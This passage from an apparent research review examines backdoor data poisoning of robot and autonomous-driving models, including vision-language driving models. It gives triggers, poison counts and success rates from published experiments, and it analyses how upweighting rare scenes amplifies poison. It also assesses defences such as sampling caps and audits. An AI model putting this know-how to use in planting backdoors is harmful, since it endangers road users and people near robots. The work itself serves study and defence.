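If the backdoor appeared at the same number of poisoned demonstrations in all five datasets, the constant-count hypothesis would hold for that behaviour over a hundredfold range. If 100 poisoned demonstrations failed among 30,000 clean ones and 300 worked, the hypothesis would be wrong, and the old assumption of a fixed percentage would be right. Testing counts in steps of about threefold would still miss a slow rise in the number needed, such as a doubling over the whole range. Researchers should test each model, and an unpoisoned model trained on the same clean data, in several hundred simulated trials with the trigger. They would need to score task failure and completion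 of the attacker's task separately, because the number of poisoned demonstrations needed for each may differ widely.

The result could depend on how long the developer trains. Many robot developers fix the number of updates in advance, as Huang and colleagues did for the earlier attacks. In their set-up, with five poisoned demonstrations, the model would train on poisoned examples about 4,000 times in a dataset of 500 demonstrations but only 40 times in one of 50,000. A backdoor could fail in the larger dataset for that reason alone, so the team should run the grid once with a fixed number of updates and once with a fixed number of passes over the data.

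The kind of clean data also matters. Extra demonstrations of the same job might interfere with the backdoor, as the conflicting adjustments in Huang and colleagues' models suggest, while demonstrations of unrelated jobs might interfere less. Demonstrations in which the trigger object is on the table and the robot correctly ignores it should protect the model most. If the blue cup appeared in 1% of 30,000 clean demonstrations, the robot would ignore it in 300 of them, and three poisoned demonstrations would probably have little effect.

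None of these studies poisoned a large collection pooled from many robots. !Imperio cites a count of 22,900 episodes from 481 separate datasets in the community dataset of LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, and estimates that matching its own 1% poisoning rate would take about 230 poisoned episodes. If the number needed stayed constant as the dataset grew, three would be enough. A test on such a collection should report what share of each robot's data is poisoned, because three episodes would be a third of a nine-episode dataset for an unusual arm. It should also record how often training draws on each robot's dataset, since that changes how often the model sees the poisoned episodes.

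## Driving models: poisoned camera and trajectory data

Carmakers collect far more data than developers of robot arms, but researchers have mostly tested poisoning on small public driving datasets. Three of the five main experiments below use nuScenes, which contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, about five and a half hours of driving in total. A carmaker with a million 20-second clips would have 1,000 times as much data.

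A conventional driving system works in stages. Some models detect lane boundaries and other road users, another predicts where those road users will go, and a planner chooses the car's path. Newer designs use a vision-language model to make driving decisions, or use networks trained to do the whole task, from sensor data to path. Researchers have planted backdoors in all of these components.

### Lane detection: 20 images among 3,626

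In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) attacked models that find lane boundaries in camera images. They used TuSimple, a public dataset with 3,626 training images. The trigger was two traffic cones close together in the next lane, one upright and one lying down. Cones are ordinary road objects, but the researchers didn't find this arrangement in common traffic datasets, so the clean images probably contained no examples that contradicted the poisoned ones.

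They added the cones to the poisoned images and redrew a lane boundary so that it led into the neighbouring lane. They measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the direction implied by the lanes the model detected. The table gives the average angle for four types of lane detector over 50 test images containing the cones.

| Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | SCNN | LaneATT | UltraFast | PolyLaneNet |
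|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.2° | 0.9° | 0.8° | 3.1° |
| 20 | 0.55% | 22.3° | 24.6° | 15.8° | 23.4° |
| 60 | 1.7% | 22.9° | 26.1° | 19.6° | 23.6° |
| 100 | 2.8% | 24.6° | 25.4° | 20.8° | 24.6° |

Twenty poisoned images caused between 76% and 97% of the error that 100 caused, and the models remained accurate on images without the cones. Since 20 was the lowest number tested, the smallest effective number could be much lower. The results fit equally well with an attack that needs 20 images at any dataset size and one that needs 0.55% of the dataset, which would be about 550,000 images in a set of 100 million.

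Later attacks on lane detection used triggers that look more like normal variation. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses shapeless spots that resemble mud on the road or lens, and reports an average gain of 25% in attack success rate over earlier methods. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) uses an image generator to make triggers that blend into the scene. Clean recordings also contain mud, with correctly labeled lanes, so a larger dataset should counteract a mud trigger more than a trigger made of cones in an arrangement nobody else has filmed.

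### Object detection: a person under an umbrella

In some attacks, the trigger is already in the data. The trigger in *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) is a person holding an umbrella overhead. The researchers found it in 1,779 (1.5%) of the 118,287 training photographs in MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with a labelled box around each object. Their attacker, who might work for an annotation contractor, changes only the labels. One version of the attack relabels the person as a "stop sign", and the other removes the person's label.

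The researchers fine-tuned two widely used detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv8, on the poisoned data for 10 and 15 passes. They then filmed people with umbrellas in varied lighting, from different angles and at distances of up to 17 metres. On average, the detectors misread or missed the person in 99% or more of the frames. In videos where people kept moving the umbrella, the average was 95% to 98%. When the umbrella was in view but not in the trigger position, the attack still took effect in 0.5% to 3.9% of frames on average.

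Zhao and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate for YOLOv3. The attack success rate rose with the rate and levelled off above about 0.9%, or roughly 1,065 images. They conclude that an attacker should choose a situation common enough to exceed that rate.

How this result applies to a larger dataset depends on what happened to the umbrella images that weren't poisoned. At the full 1.5% dose, the attacker relabelled every image that met the definition, so the local share was 100%. For the lower doses, Zhao and colleagues write that they controlled the number of images showing the situation, but don't specify whether the unpoisoned ones stayed in the dataset with correct labels.

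If those images stayed in the training set, about 710 correct ones remained alongside the 1,065 poisoned ones at the 0.9% rate, giving a local share of 60%. Poisoned images begin to outnumber correct ones at a rate of 0.75%, so the plateau would have come soon after that point. This fits the k/(k + m) model, where m is the number of clean examples of the same situation, and the required count would grow with the dataset. If the researchers removed the unpoisoned images, the local share was 100% at every poisoning rate. The plateau could then reflect a minimum of about 1,000 images, which might stay the same in a larger dataset.

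The detectors started from publicly available weights, which their publisher normally trains on MS-COCO. They had therefore probably already learned the correct labels for the same umbrella images, and the poison had to override those labels.

How many examples an attacker can poison also depends on their access to the data. Suppose a carmaker has 100 million clips, and one in 1,000 shows a pedestrian under an umbrella, or 100,000 in all. A contractor who labels the whole dataset could mislabel all of these, but one who labels a tenth of it would reach only about 10,000. Someone who can only upload new clips would have to add more than 100,000 to outnumber the correct ones.

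Some attacks need no trigger. *FedTrident* (2026) is a defence for federated learning, in which each vehicle trains a copy of a model on its own images and sends back only the updated model. It defends against attackers who control some of the vehicles and label uneven roads as smooth. Honest vehicles label uneven roads correctly, so adding more of them should weaken the effect of a fixed number of malicious ones.

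### Trajectory prediction: a car in an ordinary place

A trajectory predictor uses the recent positions of nearby vehicles to estimate where they will go. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) tested triggers disguised with realistic changes to the data. Later that year, *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of trigger, and its results depended on whether the clean data already contained something similar to the trigger.

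One study used the 32,186 training examples in nuScenes and a trajectory predictor called Autobot. The attacker drives another vehicle near the one whose path the model is predicting, and training on the poisoned data makes the model predict sudden braking. The study measured the average distance between the model's prediction and the attacker's chosen path, so a smaller distance means a stronger backdoor. An unpoisoned model's predictions were about 8.5 metres from the attacker's path, and its usual error on real paths was 3.5 metres.

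The simplest trigger was a vehicle about 25 metres ahead of or behind the target. With 10% of the data poisoned (about 3,200 examples), predictions were still 5.6 to 5.9 metres from the attacker's path. It took 30% poisoning to bring them within about 3.4 metres, and that also raised the error on clean data to 3.9 metres. Messaoud and colleagues think the likely reason is that many clean examples had a vehicle in the same position but no braking.

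The k/(k + m) model gives a similar result. Suppose a fifth of the clean examples have a vehicle in the trigger position. The attacker's path would then have a weight of 36% at 10% poisoning and 68% at 30%, so it would pass 50% somewhere between those rates. If the mix of traffic stayed the same, the number of poisoned examples needed to reach a majority would grow in proportion to the dataset.

Rarer triggers worked better. A nearby vehicle braking was hard for the model to learn as a trigger, with an error of 4.1 metres even at a 30% poisoning rate. At the same rate, the error was 2.9 metres when the vehicle slowed, sped up and slowed again, a pattern that was rare in the dataset. When the trigger was one vehicle copying another's movements, the model learned the backdoor at a 10% poisoning rate, with almost no extra error on clean data.

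The trigger was a vehicle braking in a particular position, a less common combination of two common features. With 5% of the examples poisoned, or about 1,600, the model followed the attacker's path about as closely as it normally followed real ones. Its distance from the true path rose from 3.5 to 6.7 metres when the trigger was present. The trigger worked even when the braking vehicle was behind the target, where it would normally have little influence on the target's driving.

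Hiding other vehicles during training weakened the backdoor at lower poisoning rates. When Messaoud and colleagues randomly removed three-quarters of the surrounding vehicles, the error at 10% poisoning rose to 7.5 metres, only about a metre lower than that of a model trained without poisoned data. At 30% the model still learned much of the backdoor. When the trigger vehicle was among those removed, the poisoned example showed braking without the trigger, so fewer training exposures paired the two.

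They also proposed grouping similar future paths together to reduce the work of inspecting the data. With this method, a reviewer needed to check fewer than 200 of 9,041 examples to have a 99% chance of seeing a poisoned one, even at a poisoning rate of 5%. The number of checks depends on the share of poisoned paths in a group. For the same 99% chance, seven random checks are enough if half the paths are poisoned, but about 4,600 are needed if only one in 1,000 is. If the number of poisoned examples stays constant as a dataset grows, their share of each group would tend to fall, and reviewers would need to check more paths.

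### Vision-language models: balloons and footballs

In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) attacked models that look at a camera image and recommend a driving action in words. Their attacker supplies the finished model, so the poisoned share of the training data could be much larger than an outside contributor could achieve. They edited an object into each of 3,000 front-camera images from nuScenes and paired each edited image with an answer recommending sudden braking or acceleration. They trained on these and the 3,000 original images with their normal answers, so half of the data were poisoned.

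The triggers were a traffic cone, a balloon, a football, a rose and a fire hydrant. On 1,000 other nuScenes images, the attack success rate ranged from 57% to 90%, depending on the object, the action and which of two models was attacked. The false activation rate on images without an added object was at most 3.7%. On 100 photographs of people holding real balloons, one model recommended the dangerous action 92% of the time. On 25 photographs each of cones and footballs, the rate was 65% to 92%.

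The clean half of the data kept the backdoor hidden, as clean data did in Pallakonda and colleagues' command-running agents. When trained without the clean half, the model recommended the dangerous action on 96% to 100% of ordinary images in the tests with balloons and footballs.

Ni and colleagues later fine-tuned the model backdoored with the football trigger on up to 3,000 clean images from the rear camera, and the full set reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. They didn't vary the amount of clean data mixed with the poisoned data, which would be the relevant comparison for a growing fleet dataset.

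Researchers have since tried other triggers on driving models of this kind. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) used reflections like those on glass. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combined graffiti with text triggers in different languages, and tested models with 235 million and 769 million parameters on questions about nuScenes scenes. That study compared all attacks at the same poisoning rate on one dataset, so it doesn't show how much poisoned data an attack on a larger dataset would need.

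### End-to-end driving: a rider who disappears

End-to-end driving systems learn to turn sensor data into a path or into steering and speed. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) attacked simulated driving agents that learn from recorded driving with a score for each action. One trigger was two cars overtaking at the same time, one on each side, and the attack was meant to make the agent suddenly turn left.

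At first the agents also turned when only one car overtook, because the two situations produce similar sensor data. The researchers had to add similar recordings with normal driving to make the backdoor specific to double overtakes. A carmaker's own data would contain many ordinary overtakes, so an attacker might not need to add such recordings. The data might also contain some genuine double overtakes with safe driving, which would weaken the backdoor.

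*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how an error moves through a driving system. The attack targets a video world model, which predicts the next camera frames from the previous ones. A separate planner uses the world model's internal representation of the scene to choose the car's path. In the poisoned sequences, an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet appears in four frames and is missing from the next four. The planner's own training data are clean.

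Poisoned sequences made up 2.5% or 5% of those used in each pass over the data, but the number of poisoned examples depends on whether one counts frames, sequences or exposures. For the lower dose, the researchers edited 744 frames, which supplied 1,268 training sequences. Training drew 853 of these in each pass, for about 17,000 exposures over 20 passes. The clean data came from 28,130 nuScenes sequences.

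The table covers test cases where the rider was visible in all four input frames. A choice counts as unsafe if the planner continues forward when it should slow down or give way.

| Poisoning rate | Rider vanishes from predicted frames | Planner makes unsafe choice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

At the 5% dose, the planner made an unsafe choice in 93% of the cases where the rider vanished from the predicted video, and at 2.5% it did so in 81%. At 2.5%, the rider stayed in the predicted frames in about 14% of the tests, and the planner made an unsafe choice in all of them. The rider's disappearance therefore can't fully explain the unsafe choices. The poison may have changed the internal representation that the planner uses without removing the rider from the video, so a developer who watched only the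 predicted video would miss these cases.

The trigger was fairly specific. A rider in blue caused both failures in 25% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31%, compared with 86% for the intended rider. Clean nuScenes data contain other riders who stay in view, but evidently too few resemble the trigger to prevent the backdoor. If a delivery company in a city dressed its riders in yellow, a fleet there would record many of them, and each would be a counterexample to the attacker's false pattern.

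### From a wrong output to a wrong manoeuvre

BadDreamer measured the planned path but not what would happen if a car followed it. Shuai and colleagues tested the system on recorded scenes, where the car's choices don't affect the next image. A real car that started on an unsafe path would get closer to the rider and receive new images, and the system might then correct the mistake or repeat it.

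Han and colleagues also ran their test on a small unmanned ground vehicle and a car running Baidu's Apollo driving software. When the cones were present, the ground vehicle detected a right-hand bend as a left-hand one and drove into roadside trees. This shows that an error in lane detection can determine where a vehicle goes, but the demonstration doesn't measure how often such errors cause crashes.

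The other experiments stopped earlier in the pipeline. Messaoud and colleagues didn't test how a planner would respond to the false predictions, and Ni and colleagues scored the recommended action without carrying it out. Zhao and colleagues scored individual frames from a fixed camera. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 98% of frames and the errors are independent, a camera running at 60 frames a second would still detect the pedestrian about once a second. But in their videos, the attack's failures clustered where the umbrella was near the edge of the trigger position, so a person holding it steadily might stay undetected for much longer. A car with radar or lidar would have another source of information.

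### One dataset size per experiment

The table lists the doses and triggers of the five main experiments. Each dose is the lowest for which the researchers reported a specific result, but lower doses might also work.

| Experiment | Clean or total data | Poison count | Poisoning rate | Result with the trigger | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 3,626 images | 20 | 0.55% | Lane direction wrong by 16° to 25° | Ordinary cones in an unusual arrangement |
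| Zhao and colleagues | 118,287 images | 1,779 | 1.5% | Person misread or missed in 95% or more of frames | Situation already in the data |
| Messaoud and colleagues | 32,186 examples | about 1,600 | 5% | Prediction 6.7 m from the true path, against 3.5 m | Ordinary braking in a set position |
| Ni and colleagues | 6,000 images | 3,000 | 50% | Dangerous advice in 57% to 90% of cases | Ordinary objects edited into images |
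| Shuai and colleagues | 28,130 sequences | 853 per pass | 2.5% | Rider vanishes and planner drives on in 70% of cases | Ordinary-looking rider edited into images |

All the triggers look like things a driver might see, but only Zhao and colleagues used a situation that the attacker didn't have to add to the images. Each experiment used only one training set size, so none can separate the effect of the poison count from that of the poisoning rate. Comparing the experiments can't separate them either, because three use the same five and a half hours of driving, and the models, behaviours and measures of success all differ.

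A useful experiment would fix the number of poisoned clips and add one of two kinds of clean driving data. Some runs would add clips without the trigger situation, such as motorway driving when the trigger is a rider in a city street. Others would add clips that show the situation with the correct behaviour. If the backdoor survived the first addition but faded with the second, the number of contrary examples would explain the result better than the size of the dataset. The researchers would need to sample all clips equally often, for a fixed number of passes, so that the model saw the poisoned clips the same number of times in every run.

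## Upweighted rare scenarios: what sampling weights do to a poison

If training draws every clip equally often for a fixed number of passes, the number of exposures to a poisoned clip doesn't depend on dataset size. Some developers draw certain clips more often, because most recorded driving teaches a model little. Researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company, inspected a random sample of its recordings and found that the Waymo car was the only road user moving in about half of them. In another quarter, other road users were moving but weren't necessarily close enough to affect the car. Upweighting difficult scenes gives them a larger share of training, along with any poisoned clips among them.

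### How driving developers favour difficult scenes

Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, divided more than 14,000 hours of Waymo driving into over five million 10-second segments. They trained a model to predict how likely a planner under development was to crash or nearly crash when it drove each segment in simulation. They sorted the segments by this predicted difficulty into ten equal buckets, then sampled the buckets at different rates to train driving agents. The table shows the hardest bucket's share of training, calculated from the weights listed in the paper, and how often the agents collided in simulated tests.

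| Sampling strategy | Share of draws for the hardest tenth | Draws per hard segment, relative to equal sampling | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 10% | 1 | 1.50% |
| Weights that rise during training | 10% at the start, about 35% at the end | 1 to 3.5 | 1.25% |
| Fixed weights based on the range of scores in each bucket | 57% | 5.7 | 1.17% |
| Hardest tenth only | 100% | 10 | 1.23% |

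All four agents trained on a tenth of the available segments. An agent trained on all of them with equal sampling had a collision rate of 1.46%, no better than one trained on a random tenth. Bronstein and colleagues suggest using the difficulty scores to decide which recordings to store. If a carmaker kept only the hardest tenth, the poisoning rate of any poison in that tenth would rise tenfold, but its local share would stay the same.

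The agents that trained most on hard segments did worse on easy ones, and the agent with gradually rising weights had the lowest overall failure rate. This gave Bronstein and colleagues a reason not to upweight by more than a factor of about ten.

The factor could be much larger for rarer scenes. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.39 million miles of Waymo driving for unusual situations, such as construction zones or furniture on the road. Their automatic search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers accepted 30% of those candidates, which left 0.03% of the driving. A developer who gave these scenes 10% of the draws would use each one about 330 times as often as under equal sampling. The search was for a public dataset, so the figures measure how rare the scenes are but not how heavily Waymo weights them in its own training.

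A developer can also change the balance by choosing which clips to include. NVIDIA did this for *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving model that explains its decisions in words. Its developers used rules to find clips of 16 kinds of situation, including speed bumps and other cars cutting in, then balanced the number of clips of each kind. If the numbers were exactly equal, each kind would make up about 6% of this dataset, however rare it is on the road. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes further training of Alpamayo-R1 on 10,000 randomly chosen driving trajectories plus extra sets of rare events, some recorded and some synthetic.

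### Weights for robot tasks, datasets and human corrections

Robot developers upweight small datasets so that the largest don't dominate training. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) trained a robot model on 903 million time steps from the company Physical Intelligence's own robots, plus public data. They gave each combination of task and robot a weight of n^0.43, where n is its number of samples. A combination with 100 times as many samples as another gets about seven times as many draws. Each sample in the smaller combination gets about 14 times as many draws as each sample in the larger one, because the weight per sample falls as n^−0.57.

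Other developers learn the weights. *Re-Mix* (2024) gives more weight to the robot datasets on which a model lags furthest behind a reference model, averages the weights over training, and reuses them to train the final robot policy. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) finds such weights with a small model and applies them to models of up to seven billion parameters. On 9,500 real episodes, the learned weights raised the average success rate from 68.4% to 76.2% and the rate on the worst dataset from 51.4% to 68.5%, compared with equal weights for every dataset.

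Giving every dataset equal weight already favours small ones. In the LeRobot community collection, a dataset of nine episodes would get 0.21% of the draws this way, compared with 0.04% if every episode had the same chance. If three of its episodes were poisoned, the model would see them about five times as often.

Human corrections can get even more weight. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a person watched a simulated robot and took over when it was about to fail, for example while inserting a pod into a coffee machine. Each training batch was then split evenly between the person's actions and the robot's own. If the corrections made up 5% of the data, each would be drawn ten times as often as under equal sampling. Policies trained this way did better than policies trained on the same amount of ordinary demonstrations.

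Some newer methods also assume that corrections are good. *π*0.6* (2025), a later robot model, is trained with every human correction labeled as a good action, which the paper calls reasonable if "human experts always provide good corrective actions". In *BEE* (2026), the part of the system that learns to adjust the robot's proposed actions trains only on corrections. An operator who gave false corrections would therefore have much more influence over these systems than someone who supplied the same number of ordinary time steps.

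### How many exposures the weights add

Suppose a rare scene makes up a fraction f of the N clips in a dataset, and the developer gives it a share s of the draws. Over T draws, the scene gets sT draws spread over fN clips, so each clip gets sT/(fN). If training lasts for the equivalent of e passes over the data, T is eN, and k poisoned clips of that scene give

e × k × s/f exposures.

N cancels out, as it does under equal sampling, but each clip now gets s/f times as many draws. The local share doesn't change, because draws of the scene's clean clips increase by the same factor.

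For example, a carmaker might have a million clips, of which 1,000 show level crossings and ten of those are poisoned. Over ten million draws, equal sampling draws each clip ten times, so poisoned clips are drawn 100 times in total. If the carmaker gives level crossings 10% of the draws, each crossing clip is drawn 1,000 times and poisoned clips are drawn 10,000 times in total. Poisoned clips make up 1% of the level-crossing draws in both cases.

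The table shows what happens if the carmaker collects ten times as much data while the attacker still supplies ten clips. In the last two rows, none of the new clips show level crossings.

| Clips in total | Level-crossing clips | Draws | Local share of poison | Exposures, equal sampling | Exposures, crossings at 10% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 10 million | 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
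| 10 million | 10,000 | 10 million | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 10 million | 1% | 10 | 10,000 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 100 million | 1% | 100 | 100,000 |

If the mix of scenes stays the same, upweighting gives the poison 100 times as many exposures in every row, and the exposures still change with dataset size as they do under equal sampling. If the new clips show other scenes, the fixed 10% share keeps the exposures at 10,000 with the same number of draws and raises them to 100,000 with ten times as many draws. Adding motorway driving would then give the poisoned crossing clips more influence.

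The π0 weighting has a milder version of this effect. If one small combination of task and robot contains poison and the data for every other combination grow a hundredfold, the small combination's share of the draws falls about sevenfold. If the developer also trains for 100 times as many draws, the number of exposures to the poison rises about 14-fold.

Whether the extra exposures matter depends on whether the clean clips contradict the poison. In the earlier illustrative model, the weight of the attacker's action is k/(k + m + c), where m counts clean clips of the same situation and c is the resistance from everything else. Here we count exposures instead of clips and set c to 1,000, which corresponds to 100 clips over ten passes. If the attacker wants the car to ignore every level crossing, the poison's weight is 0.9% under equal sampling and 1.0% when crossings get 10% of the draws.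 Upweighting barely helps this attack because the 990 clean crossing clips get the same boost.

If the attacker wants the car to ignore only crossings with a sticker that no clean clip contains, m is zero and the weight rises from 9% to 91%. Ten times as many clean crossing clips wouldn't lower the 91% if the number of draws also grew tenfold. These figures assume that 1,000 draws of one clip teach the model as much as one draw each of 1,000 different clips, which probably overstates the poison's effect.

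### Ten clips seen a thousand times each

A model can fit a repeated clip by memorising details that occur only in that clip, such as a particular street or the shape of a cloud. Different poisoned clips share fewer such details, so the model has more reason to learn the trigger they have in common. The regression model of Clarke and colleagues gives a rough idea of the difference if each poisoned clip has one feature of its own as well as the trigger. Let k be the number of different poisoned clips, E their total exposures, and r how much harder the model finds it to learn from the trigger than from a clip's own details. The weight that the model puts on the trigger is then

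w = 1 / (1 + c/E + r/k).

Repeating the clips raises E and shrinks the middle term, but only more varied clips shrink the last term. The table uses c = 1,000 and r = 30, where r is the ratio between the two penalties and 30 is the value Clarke and colleagues used for illustration.

| Different poisoned clips | Draws of each | Exposures | Weight on the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 7% |
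| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 24% |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 88% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 91% |

Upweighting more than triples the weight that ten clips give to the trigger, but further repetition could not raise that weight above 25%. The result depends heavily on r, which would be 1 if the trigger were as easy to learn as a clip's own details. Ten clips drawn 1,000 times each would then give a weight of 83%.

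Experiments support the idea that variety matters, though most test it indirectly. Carlini and Terzis trained image-caption models on poisoned images with a checkerboard patch, placed either always in the same corner or at random positions. Adding more poisoned images barely strengthened the backdoor when the patch stayed in one corner, but made it far stronger when the position varied. The added images were still different photographs, so exact repeats might strengthen the backdoor even less.

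*A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023) compared ways of choosing which of an image classifier's training images to poison. The 500 images that changed least when poisoned made a stronger backdoor than the 500 that changed most, but a random selection beat both. The researchers conclude that the diversity of the poisoned set matters, as does each poisoned image's similarity to its original.

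Repetition was enough for the 1,000 copies of each photograph in the LAION-400M test and for the three repeated-moment episodes that froze the smolVLA arm, though in those tests the model had to learn only one picture or one fixed position. Clarke and colleagues found that repeated poison worked nearly as well as new examples once clean data were present. But they started from 5,000 varied examples, so their result is weak evidence about repeating ten driving clips.

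Synthetic data could remove some of the limits on repetition. *M4World* (2026) adapted a video generator to clips of trucks hauling trees, which appeared fewer than five times in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving, and trained a car's detector on the synthetic clips it generated. The detector found more of these trucks and remained about as good on ordinary scenes. If one of five source clips were poisoned, it would make up 20% of the data used to adapt the generator, which might turn it into many different poisoned clips. The experiment didn't involve poison, so it is uncertain whether a generator would preserve a trigger or a false label.

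### Poisoned data and rebalanced training

The main driving and robot poisoning experiments don't combine poison with upweighted rare scenes. The closest evidence comes from fairness research, where developers also give small groups more influence on the model. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers that must make errors at similar rates in two groups of people. An attacker adds training examples to make the classifier less accurate overall. In one version the attacker can only choose genuine examples, and in another the attacker can also mislabel them.

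The attacks did much more damage to classifiers trained under the fairness rule than to ordinary ones, and the damage grew as the rule became stricter. The attacker did best by adding examples to the smallest group with the rarest label. To equalise its error rates, the classifier then gave up accuracy on the larger group. Small groups are vulnerable because each of their examples counts for more when groups are weighted equally. Suppose one group has 9,900 examples and the other has 100, and the attacker adds 100 to the smaller group. The poison is about 1% of the data, but if both groups count equally, it has 25% of the total influence.

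*FR-Train* (2020) reports a similar problem with a simpler label-flipping attack. The false labels made the data look more biased than it really was, so a standard fairness method overcorrected and lost accuracy. These experiments support the idea that equalising groups helps an attacker, but they measure general accuracy rather than backdoors. Their attacker also needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, or at least of the small group, so they don't show that a constant number of poisoned examples would be enough.

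The evidence from backdoors is thin. Lin and colleagues trained on imbalanced image data without rebalancing it, and when Pang and colleagues corrected for class size, one of their attacks worked less well on images from rare classes. They also note that poisoned images can dominate a rare target class. Their dataset had about 14,000 images, so the 10% dose was about 1,400 poisoned images, compared with 100 clean ones in the smallest class. A developer who set weights by the number of images with each label would no longer treat that class as rare and would give each of its images less weight. An attacker who adds many examples to a group can therefore lose some of the benefit of upweighting, whereas ten clips among 1,000 barely change the group's size.

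Hard-example mining, which trains more often on examples the model gets wrong, could favour the poison more directly. A clip whose label contradicts those of similar clean clips may keep a high error throughout training, and the error alone doesn't show whether the clip is difficult or mislabelled. Sima and colleagues saw a related effect with ordinary noisy data. When they weighted datasets by error alone, without the reference model, the weights moved towards noisy datasets. The average success rate was 3.8% lower than with the reference model, and the success rate on the worst dataset was 14.3% lower.

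The reference model helps because both models do equally badly on data that no model could learn from, so such data get no extra weight. But a backdoor can be learned. If the reference model had learned it and the new model hadn't, the difference in their errors would raise the weight of the poisoned clips. Ten poisoned clips among 1,000 would have little effect on the dataset's average error, so methods that weight whole datasets should be less affected by the poison than methods that weight single clips.

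Reinforcement learning raises the same issue because many systems replay certain experiences more often, usually those the model predicted worst. *BAFFLE* (2022) describes an attack that poisons recorded experiences and attaches high rewards to the bad actions. The paper gives the dose as a poisoning rate and reports that a higher rate makes the agent respond more to the trigger but tends to harm its ordinary performance. If a developer replayed poorly predicted or highly rewarded experiences more often, the poison's share of training could be well above its share of the data.

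### Limiting the extra exposures

A developer can draw rare clips often but count each draw for less. Bronstein and colleagues tried this in separate experiments that drew more often from the buckets where the agent was doing badly. They multiplied the error on each segment by its natural frequency divided by its sampling frequency, and also tested weaker corrections by raising that ratio to a power between 0 and 1. In the fleet example, the full correction would count each of the poison's 10,000 exposures at 1%, so their combined effect would be similar to that of 100 ordinary exposures. It would also remove most of the extra emphasis on clean crossing clips that the upweighting was meant to provide. A square-root correction would count each exposure at 10%.

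The table shows how other measures would change the fleet example, with a million clips and level crossings at 10% of ten million draws.

| Measure | Poisoned clips left | Exposures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10,000 |
| At most 100 draws of any clip | 10 | 1,000 |
| At most two crossing clips from any vehicle, if one vehicle supplied all the poison | 2 | about 2,000 |
| Removal of duplicates, if the ten clips are copies of one | 1 | about 1,000 |

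If each clip could be drawn at most 100 times, the 1,000 crossing clips would make up only 1% of the training. To reach 10% within that limit, the carmaker would need 10,000 crossing clips, and the added genuine clips would also lower the poison's share of crossing clips to 0.1%. Recording more level crossings therefore protects the model in a way that recording more motorways doesn't, because motorway clips wouldn't reduce that share.

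A cap for each vehicle or contributor is most useful when the attacker controls only one of them. It does little if the poison comes from a labelling contractor who handles clips from the whole fleet. Sima and colleagues use a softer limit, an entropy term that rewards spreading the weight over many datasets. Without it, the weights collapsed onto a few noisy datasets. The term keeps one dataset from dominating training but doesn't limit a single contributor within a dataset.

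Removing duplicates from the dataset does not prevent repeated draws of a single clip, which cause the extra exposures in the fleet example. Removing near-duplicates may also discard useful clean clips, because many recordings of the same level crossing look alike.

Upweighted groups are also small enough for people to inspect. Watching all 1,000 crossing clips at 20 seconds each would take under six hours. For Alpamayo-R1, a second annotator checks every human-labelled clip, and experienced auditors check 10% to 20% of them again. Annotators also remove clips that show illegal or unsafe driving, which should catch a car driving through a closed crossing. These steps apply to the human-labelled clips, about a tenth of the dataset.

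Auditors who checked a random 10% to 20% of the crossing clips would have a 65% to 89% chance of picking at least one of the ten poisoned ones. A random 1% check of the whole dataset would cover 50 to 100 times as many clips but have only a 10% chance of including one. An audit of a weighted dataset should therefore choose clips in proportion to how often training draws them.
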